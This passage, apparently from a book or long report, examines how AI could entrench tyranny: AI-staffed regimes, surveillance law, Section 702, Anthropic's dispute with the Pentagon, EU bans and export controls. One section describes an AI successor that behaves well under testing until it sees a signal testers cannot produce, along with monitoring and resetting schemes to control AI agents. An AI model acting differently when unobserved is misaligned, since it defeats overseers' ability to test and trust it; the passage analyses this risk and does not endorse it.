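Even large autocracies depend on these imports. According to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026), up to 80% of the cameras in use in Russia in 2024 came from China and carried Russian brand names. Iran has bought face recognition from both countries. Chinese companies also let anyone download and modify many of their language models, so a foreign police force could run one without China's continued help.

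Some governments go beyond trade. Ta Nea's *Αυταρχικές συνεργασίες και τυραννία* (2026), an article in a Greek newspaper, cites an index of more than 75,000 cases of collaboration between autocracies since January 2024, over half of which involved Iran, China or Russia. The count doesn't measure how much each case mattered. In one of the article's examples, Kenya's government helped foreign security forces abduct dissidents who had taken refuge in Kenya, so people who escape a regime may not be safe abroad.

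Companies can sell surveillance tools to customers whose politics they don't share. Israel, a democracy, lets private firms export software that breaks into phones. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Exporting Spyware to Surveilling Activists* reports that investigators have linked one such product, Pegasus, to the surveillance of journalists in Mexico and opposition politicians in India.

Shared politics doesn't guarantee support either. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, when both were communist. Ten years later, communist Vietnam drove Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, who were also communist, from power. The surveillance trade helps many dictators control their own people, but it doesn't commit them to rescue one another.

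### Whether rivalry would continue

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, considers which causes of political change technology could remove. He thinks it could end ageing and greatly reduce disorder and shortages. He considers competition between states the hardest cause to remove, because a government with perfect control at home could still be attacked from abroad.

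He sees several ways competition might still end. If AI could do scientific research by itself, a lead of a few months might amount to several centuries of progress. The great powers might divide up territory and commit themselves not to attack. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody tried to conquer anyone.

MacAskill argues that if defence became that easy, the existing balance of power could last indefinitely. A dictatorship could then become permanent without ruling more than one country, but free countries would be just as safe from invasion. Officials in the dictatorships would also still be able to see how prosperous the free countries were.

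### How an institution could last for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that a regime could last. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

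They argue that this is feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They assume human-level AI, and expect that with enough time and money engineers could solve alignment, the still-unsolved problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims they choose. For the last part of the argument, they also assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so they don't address how it would gain that dominance.

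The first requirement is to store the founder's values without loss. Judges interpreting a written constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought about things they never imagined. A stored AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founder could answer new questions directly. Computers can also copy the system exactly and repair damaged copies by comparing them with others. Protecting a long calculation in this way takes surprisingly little extra computation, because the duplication needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the duplication needed at each step. With copies on several continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

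The institution also needs agents to carry out those values. AI systems would do the work of its soldiers, police, officials and engineers, so no group of people could bring it down by refusing to work. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for the institution than for AI companies today, because human-level systems would be enough and it could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors.

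These agents would have to keep learning about the world, and what they learned might change their aims. To keep their aims from changing, the institution could regularly reset each one to an earlier, tested state. For a difficult decision, the institution could start up the original version, brief it on the facts and ask it for a ruling. Agents that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and several copies could vote.

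Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. At the extreme, it would assign a human-level AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching all eight billion would cost about six times the world's yearly economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, watching everyone would cost about 6% of today's output.

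They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. If its AI enforcers were truly loyal, it could let people say almost anything, because nothing they said could threaten it. A permanent regime might therefore interfere less in private life than East Germany did, yet still leave people no way to replace it.

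### Eleven copies and a vote

Suppose that 11 copies of an AI judge each make a mistake in 1% of cases, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies make the mistake together. The chance of exactly six mistakes is

462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of 11. Adding the much smaller chances of seven or more gives about 4.4 in 10 billion. An institution that made a million such decisions a day would get one wrong about every six years.

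If one case in a thousand misled all the copies in the same way, the majority would be wrong about a thousand times a day, however many copies voted. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions. A meteor that destroys a computer also destroys any spare copies of the data stored on it. Similarly, a confusing question could mislead every copy of a model at once.

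A shared mistake doesn't always make the regime less stable, though. If every copy misunderstands the founder in the same way, the regime may pursue the wrong goal for a thousand years. What could threaten its survival is something that changes all the copies together, such as an argument that convinces them all that the founder was wrong. Briefing the copies differently would make some of their errors more independent, and the institution could treat serious disagreement among them as a warning.

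### An AI as a dictator's successor

Leaving an AI in charge would be one way to solve the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. In that case, no successor like Khrushchev could have come to power and denounced him.

Copies of Stalin would have been dangerous to one another. He had many of his own colleagues shot, and each copy would know that the others were capable of the same. Finnveden and colleagues argue that copies of any one person could come into conflict, because people want things for themselves. They think an AI designed to serve the regime would be more reliable than an imitation of its founder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replace its AI workers with fresh copies.

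This may help the most secure dictators much more than the average one. Caplan thinks succession did more than anything else to change the Soviet and Chinese systems. But Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, so a longer life would do little for them. Stalin and Mao, however, were secure enough to die in office, and a faithful successor might have preserved what they had built.

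The founder would also have to know how his AI successor would behave after his death. He could simulate his death to test it, using testers at least as capable as the AI, who should notice any clue that would tell it that it was being tested. But the AI might behave well until it saw a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever such a signal appears, and using tools that read its intentions directly. A dictator without those tools would be taking a large risk, and he would not be alive to correct a mistake.

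### The arithmetic of a thousand years

Single-party regimes have lasted somewhat less than 30 years on average. If a type of regime lasts 30 years on average, its risk of ending in any year is about 1 ÷ 30, or 3.3%. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a yearly risk of about 0.07%, which is the value of r that solves (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5. That risk is about 48 times lower.

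| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3% | about 2 in a quadrillion |
| 0.33% | 72% | 3.5% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

If AI removed nine-tenths of a tyranny's yearly risk of falling, the regime would have a good chance of lasting a century and an even chance of lasting about two. For an even chance of lasting a millennium, AI would have to remove about 98% of that risk. Perfect control at home would not be enough to reach those odds if foreign attack alone had a 0.2% chance of bringing down the regime each year.

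The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a regime might use each period of safety to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government has a 90% chance of surviving its first 10 years, then a 90% chance of surviving the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Its chance of surviving seven such periods, which total 1,270 years, would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. A ruler would therefore not need all the technology for a thousand-year regime on the first day. But the regime's yearly risk of falling would have to halve from each period to the next, from about 1% in the first to less than 0.02% in the seventh.

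### Drift, factions and surprises

Resetting an AI protects its original aims only if the AI can still apply them. Suppose a regime stores an AI constitutional judge in 2040 and consults it in 2340. The judge must first learn three centuries of history, and whoever summarizes that history can influence the ruling. The meaning of a word like "citizen" may also have changed, especially if many of the regime's inhabitants are machines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies of the judge differently and letting them argue about what the others should be told. If that failed, the regime could ban the troublesome question, or even stop work on philosophy and technology altogether.

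Stopping progress might work for a world regime, but a regime with rivals would face Caplan's totalitarian dilemma again. The paper expresses less certainty about alignment and drift than about storing values or keeping control. It finds no convincing objection to complete stability, but admits that it can't rule out every source of drift.

Factions could appear before the regime was secure. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, that AI might enforce a promise not to split, or that a single government might already control them all.

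AI officials could also form factions if those in different regions came to interpret the founder's wishes differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having one central authority settle such questions. That would give an attacker a single target, and they say their main uncertainty about keeping control is whether a hack could cause worldwide damage in such a centralised system. Several independent authorities would be harder to hack but might disagree, so a regime could reduce either danger but probably not both at once.

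New technology might upset even a united regime. If millions of drones obeyed any order with the right digital signature, someone who learned to forge signatures could command them all. The discoveries about encryption in late 2026 showed how suddenly people can lose confidence in such a protection. MacAskill replies that surprises would become rarer as inventors ran out of major discoveries to make, and Finnveden and colleagues add that a regime with overwhelming strength could survive most of them. But nobody knows how many major discoveries remain, and a regime that banned research to avoid surprises would have no way to learn the number.

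Economic shocks are another possible threat. Veitch argues that competition for AI will draw authoritarian states into the booms and busts of the world economy, and that automation will leave them with growing numbers of unemployed and angry citizens. This is a serious problem for a national regime that still relies on human police, but it would matter much less to a world regime with loyal machines and no foreign competitors.

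### Preserving a free constitution

A free society could use the same methods to protect itself. AI systems could refuse to help anyone cancel an election or imprison critics, and keep refusing after the people who designed them had died. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes its people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but accepts that permanent protection for human rights could be good.

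How good such a society was would depend on what it preserved. MacAskill compares AI judges with raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The constitution they helped write in 1787 protected slavery, and it barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves. Machines that permanently enforced that constitution would have preserved its protection of slavery along with elections and trial by jury.

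A safer design would leave most laws open to change and have the machines protect the procedures for changing them, including fair elections, free debate and independent courts. Citizens would still need some way to correct the machines. But if a large majority could retrain them, a demagogue who won that majority could turn the machines against everyone else. If nobody could retrain them, a mistake in their design might last as long as a tyranny would.

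## Can law, companies and defensive technology hold surveillance back?

In today's democracies, the limits on AI surveillance depend on legislators, judges, company managers and engineers, and no machine yet enforces a constitution. Any of these people may later change their minds, so the value of a limit depends partly on who could remove it and how long that would take.

### How democracies use AI surveillance now

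Many American police forces rent cameras from Flock Safety, whose software lets officers search for a car by its number plate, colour or dents. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) puts the number of these cameras at 120,000. Police forces can share their records, so an officer in one state can follow a car through many others. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that local police had run searches on behalf of immigration officers. It also reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras to find a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his officers feared for her safety.

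Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people who are in the country illegally, agreed in 2025 to pay Palantir about $30 million for software that helps it choose and track them. ICE officers also use a phone app that compares a face with government photographs. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the picture for 15 years, even for citizens.

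Governments defend such tools on safety grounds. Number-plate cameras help police find stolen cars and abducted children, and intelligence agencies say they need foreign messages to stop terrorists and spies. The US government says one such programme contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure measures how much officials use the programme, not how much they would miss without it or whether they need to search it for Americans.

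### What American law allows without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution generally requires the police to get a judge's warrant before they search someone's home or private papers. Courts long held that the amendment gave little protection to records a person had handed to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed that rule and held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company.

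Agencies can often get similar records by paying for them. A weather app, for example, sells its users' locations to a data broker, who sells them to the government. Because the agencies haven't forced any company to hand over the data, they treat this as an ordinary purchase. Don Bell, a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, told Mother Jones that it is like a police officer paying your landlord to let him into your flat.

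| What an agency wants | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| The text of an American's emails, from her email provider | Usually |
| A week of her phone's locations, from the phone company | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Similar location records, from a data broker | No |
| Pictures of her number plate on public roads | Generally no |
| A face-recognition search using a picture of her in the street | Not under federal law, though some states and cities restrict it |
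| Her emails to a foreigner abroad whom the agencies are watching | No |

Courts may eventually treat a dense network of cameras differently from a few. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts let police use records from cameras on two bridges without a warrant, but said that such use could count as a search if there were enough cameras.

These rules mostly cover how the state gets a record. They put fewer limits on what it may work out by combining records, which used to take an analyst days. Suppose an agency buys the locations of every phone that was at a demonstration. It finds where each phone stays overnight, looks up the residents' names in property records, and has a language model read their public posts and write a page about each person. It might not need a warrant for any of these steps. A coalition letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*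 likewise argues that AI lets the government piece together people's habits, associations and beliefs cheaply.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill. Cities have acted faster, and in November 2026 voters in several cities chose to remove Flock cameras or require public approval for new ones. But a city can't control its neighbours' cameras and may not fully control its own. In 2025 Illinois officials found that Flock had given US border agents access to Illinois camera records, despite a state law against using such records for immigration enforcement.

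### Section 702

Much of the president's briefing comes from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. They target hundreds of thousands of these foreigners a year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and can later search for them by her name without a warrant. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for those searches failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

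The FBI says it has fixed earlier abuses. It reported about three million searches for Americans in 2021 and about 57,000 in 2023, and its director, Kash Patel, says more than 99% of its searches now comply with the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* disputes this, describing a secret court ruling that criticised the agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without recording that as a search.

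Unrecorded searches can make a compliance rate misleading. Suppose agents log 10,000 searches and break the rules in 100 of them, so the compliance rate is 99%. If they run another 1,000 searches through a filter that doesn't follow the rules or log the searches, the true rate is 9,900 out of 11,000, or 90%, but an auditor who sees only the log will still report 99%. Nobody outside the government knows how many unrecorded searches there actually were.

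Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the programme for a year at a time and that the agencies may continue until its latest approval runs out on 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial fall in the number of messages collected. He still wants a quick renewal, in case companies start refusing to cooperate.

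The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the power until 2029. Its bill included monthly reviews of the FBI's searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against considering it. In December 2026, lawmakers are arguing about whether to renew the power before a Congress with Democratic majorities meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has urged Republicans to renew it now, because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, thinks a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The yearly defence bill is the most likely choice, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that it might fail for the first time in decades because of disagreements over spending and the war with Iran.

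Because the dispute doesn't follow party lines, reformers have an unusual chance to win support from more than one party, but a change of government would not by itself bring in a warrant rule.

### Anthropic's two limits

Companies that build AI, like Congress, can refuse to allow mass surveillance, and Anthropic tried to. American intelligence and defence agencies have used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human direction. Most of the public facts about the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what neither side disputed.

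The limits were weaker than they sound, because they were only contractual promises and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off after delivery. They also gave foreigners no protection, because the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. American law does have gaps on surveillance. An agency could buy Americans' location records in bulk, have Claude study them, and call that a lawful use.

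The Pentagon replied that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint, who already have to obey the law. It also feared relying on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials phone the company whenever they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital product.

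The Pentagon has a good point about democracy, since nobody elected Anthropic and a limit written by Congress would bind every AI company. But Congress has not written one for purchased data, and until it does, the Pentagon's rule would let officials do anything that legislators have failed to forbid.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally applied the supply-chain label under two laws, and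 Anthropic challenged the label in two courts.

### Two courts and two laws

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. But Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label under the second law because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

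Judge Lin made her decision final on 27 August. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military equipment. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

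The ruling still allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from companies that accept its terms. Judge Lin did not decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance, or whether a supplier may forbid it. Her decision protects a company that speaks out from government retaliation, but it doesn't stop the government from using another company's model to surveil Americans. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

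On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law behind that label covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if the motive was good. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" must mean something hostile or deceptive in a law about sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let the government punish any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that even a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay might now count as a risk.

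That ruling matters beyond Anthropic because it gives other companies that want military work a reason to leave refusals out of their models. The majority treated built-in refusals as grounds for exclusion, even though they restrain a user much more than a contract clause does. A secretive customer can simply break its word on a clause, but it may have to retrain a model that has learned to refuse before using it for the same purpose.

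On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

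Anthropic could also afford the fight better than most companies. It told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, but investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion. A small supplier that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### The European bans

The European Union's AI Act restrains governments as well as companies, and has banned several kinds of surveillance since February 2025. One ban covers social scoring, defined quite narrowly. It applies to systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, but only if the rating leads to treatment that is out of proportion to what they did, or that harms them in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A bank may still judge a borrower by his record of repaying loans, but a city could not refuse him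 a council flat because software had marked him down for arguing with a bus driver. The ban might cover some welfare risk scores like those in the Netherlands.

A second ban stops police from using live face recognition and similar systems in public places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or the victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life
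- finding suspects in serious crimes from a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery.

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

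The Act has two gaps that matter more than the exceptions. It doesn't apply to AI that a government uses purely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out the intelligence agencies. The ban also covers only live identification. Police face much looser rules if they record a march and identify the marchers the following week, though being identified later may frighten people just as much.

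Hungary soon tested the second gap. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway and fine them up to about €500. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police send pictures to a state institute for matching, so the government could argue that the identification was not live. Civil liberties groups answered that a short delay makes no difference. The European Commission said it was studying the law. In June well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest, and the police then announced that they would not fine the marchers. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them sooner than European law did.

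Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. No authority had announced a fine by the end of 2025, and several governments had not chosen the bodies that would enforce the rules. The lack of fines could mean that companies were obeying or that nobody was checking. The bans' main effect has probably been to discourage projects that never became public, and this effect is the hardest to measure.

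### Keeping chips from dictators

Democracies can also try to limit surveillance abroad. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies because of their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Since October 2022 it has also restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Such restrictions are also central to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies.

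These controls work much better against training the most capable models than against reading people's messages, because only training takes huge numbers of the best chips. Reading everything people say in a country of China's size would mean processing about 350 million tokens a second. If we roughly assume that one good chip running a small model can read 20,000 tokens a second, about 17,000 chips could keep up. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell China more than a million H20 chips, which were weakened to comply with the controls, in 2024 alone.

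Export controls therefore came too late to stop China from reading text in bulk. They may still delay the stronger systems that could replace soldiers and officials, and could make continuous video analysis more expensive. How long the controls last depends on the US government, which stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that they could resume. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much better chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

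### Encryption and Buterin's proposal

End-to-end encryption protects people from their own government as well as from foreign ones, which is why democracies also try to weaken it. In January 2025 British officials secretly ordered Apple to give them access to customers' encrypted backups. The next month, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup protection in Britain. The American government objected and later said that Britain had backed down. Apple's customers had no say in this, and most could not have replaced the protection themselves.

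A government can also leave encryption alone and order phones to check messages before encrypting them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required this to find pictures of child abuse. After years of protest, the member states' governments left compulsory scanning out of their common position in November 2025. Such a system would be easy to extend, because a phone that can run a language model could check for much more than pictures. A separate danger is that AI could find new weaknesses in encryption.

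Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants engineers to build protections that don't depend on one company or government. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and leave power widely spread. He calls this "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them, and gives Switzerland, with its mountains, as an example.

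Defensive technology partly answers Bostrom's case for watching everyone. Suppose a terrorist releases a germ and each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters, ultraviolet lamps and better masks prevent 70% of infections, each infected person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. These defences work even if the police didn't know about the terrorist. But some weapons may have no good defence, like the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined.

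Buterin also favours tools that reveal less about their users. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can prove that a statement is true without showing the evidence. A customer's phone could prove to a shop that the government has certified her as over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth, so the shop could not sell those details to a data broker. An AI assistant that runs on its owner's computer could answer her questions without sending them to a company.

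The evidence on how well such tools withstand a hostile government is mixed. Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. In 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. The program kept running because its decentralised design meant nobody could delete it. But most users left at first, and American prosecutors charged its developers. A court ruled against the ban in 2024, and the Treasury lifted it the next year. Users in Russia or China could not have counted on a court to protect them in this way.

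Decentralised AI can help the police too, since they can download the same models as dissidents. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough against superintelligence. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested, as a last resort, making large AI chips need weekly approval from several international bodies. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to cut off a single enemy. But whoever controlled the approving bodies could still stop most of the world's AI.

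### Who could remove each restraint

| Restraint | Who could remove it, and how fast | Who could get around it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants for phone-company records | The Supreme Court, over several years | Agencies that buy similar data, immediately |
| Rules for searching Section 702 data | Congress, in weeks if its leaders agree | Agencies that leave searches out of the log, immediately |
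| A city's ban on plate cameras | The council or the voters, in weeks or months | Police who search a neighbouring town's cameras, immediately |
| An AI company's refusal | Its managers, in a day | A government that changes supplier, in about six months |
| The EU's bans | The EU's parliament and governments, usually in a year or more | A government that claims national security, until a court stops it |
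| Chip export controls | The US president, in days or weeks | Smugglers, and firms that rent chips abroad |
| Encryption in a popular app | The company that makes it, with one update | Police who seize or hack a phone, in hours or days |
| Decentralised privacy tools | Nobody, once enough people have copies | A government that punishes users, in weeks |

The six months for changing supplier is how long the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. The other times are rough, but in most rows getting around the restraint could be faster than repealing it. People who watch only for changes in the law may therefore notice too late that someone has bypassed a restraint.

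The eight restraints are also less independent than they seem, because an American president can weaken several of them. He can relax export controls, choose AI suppliers and direct the agencies that search the Section 702 data. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews that programme, and left it with too few members to make decisions. He could not repeal a law or overrule a court alone. Limits take longest to remove when removing them requires the consent of people outside the executive. This is also true in Europe, where one government can ignore the AI Act for a while but can't repeal it.

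Deleting data protects people in a different way, because a later government cannot search records that no longer exist. New Hampshire requires police to delete number-plate records within three minutes unless the car is on a wanted list, whereas Flock normally keeps them for 30 days. The state's legislators could repeal that rule in a single session, but repeal would not recover the records police had already deleted.
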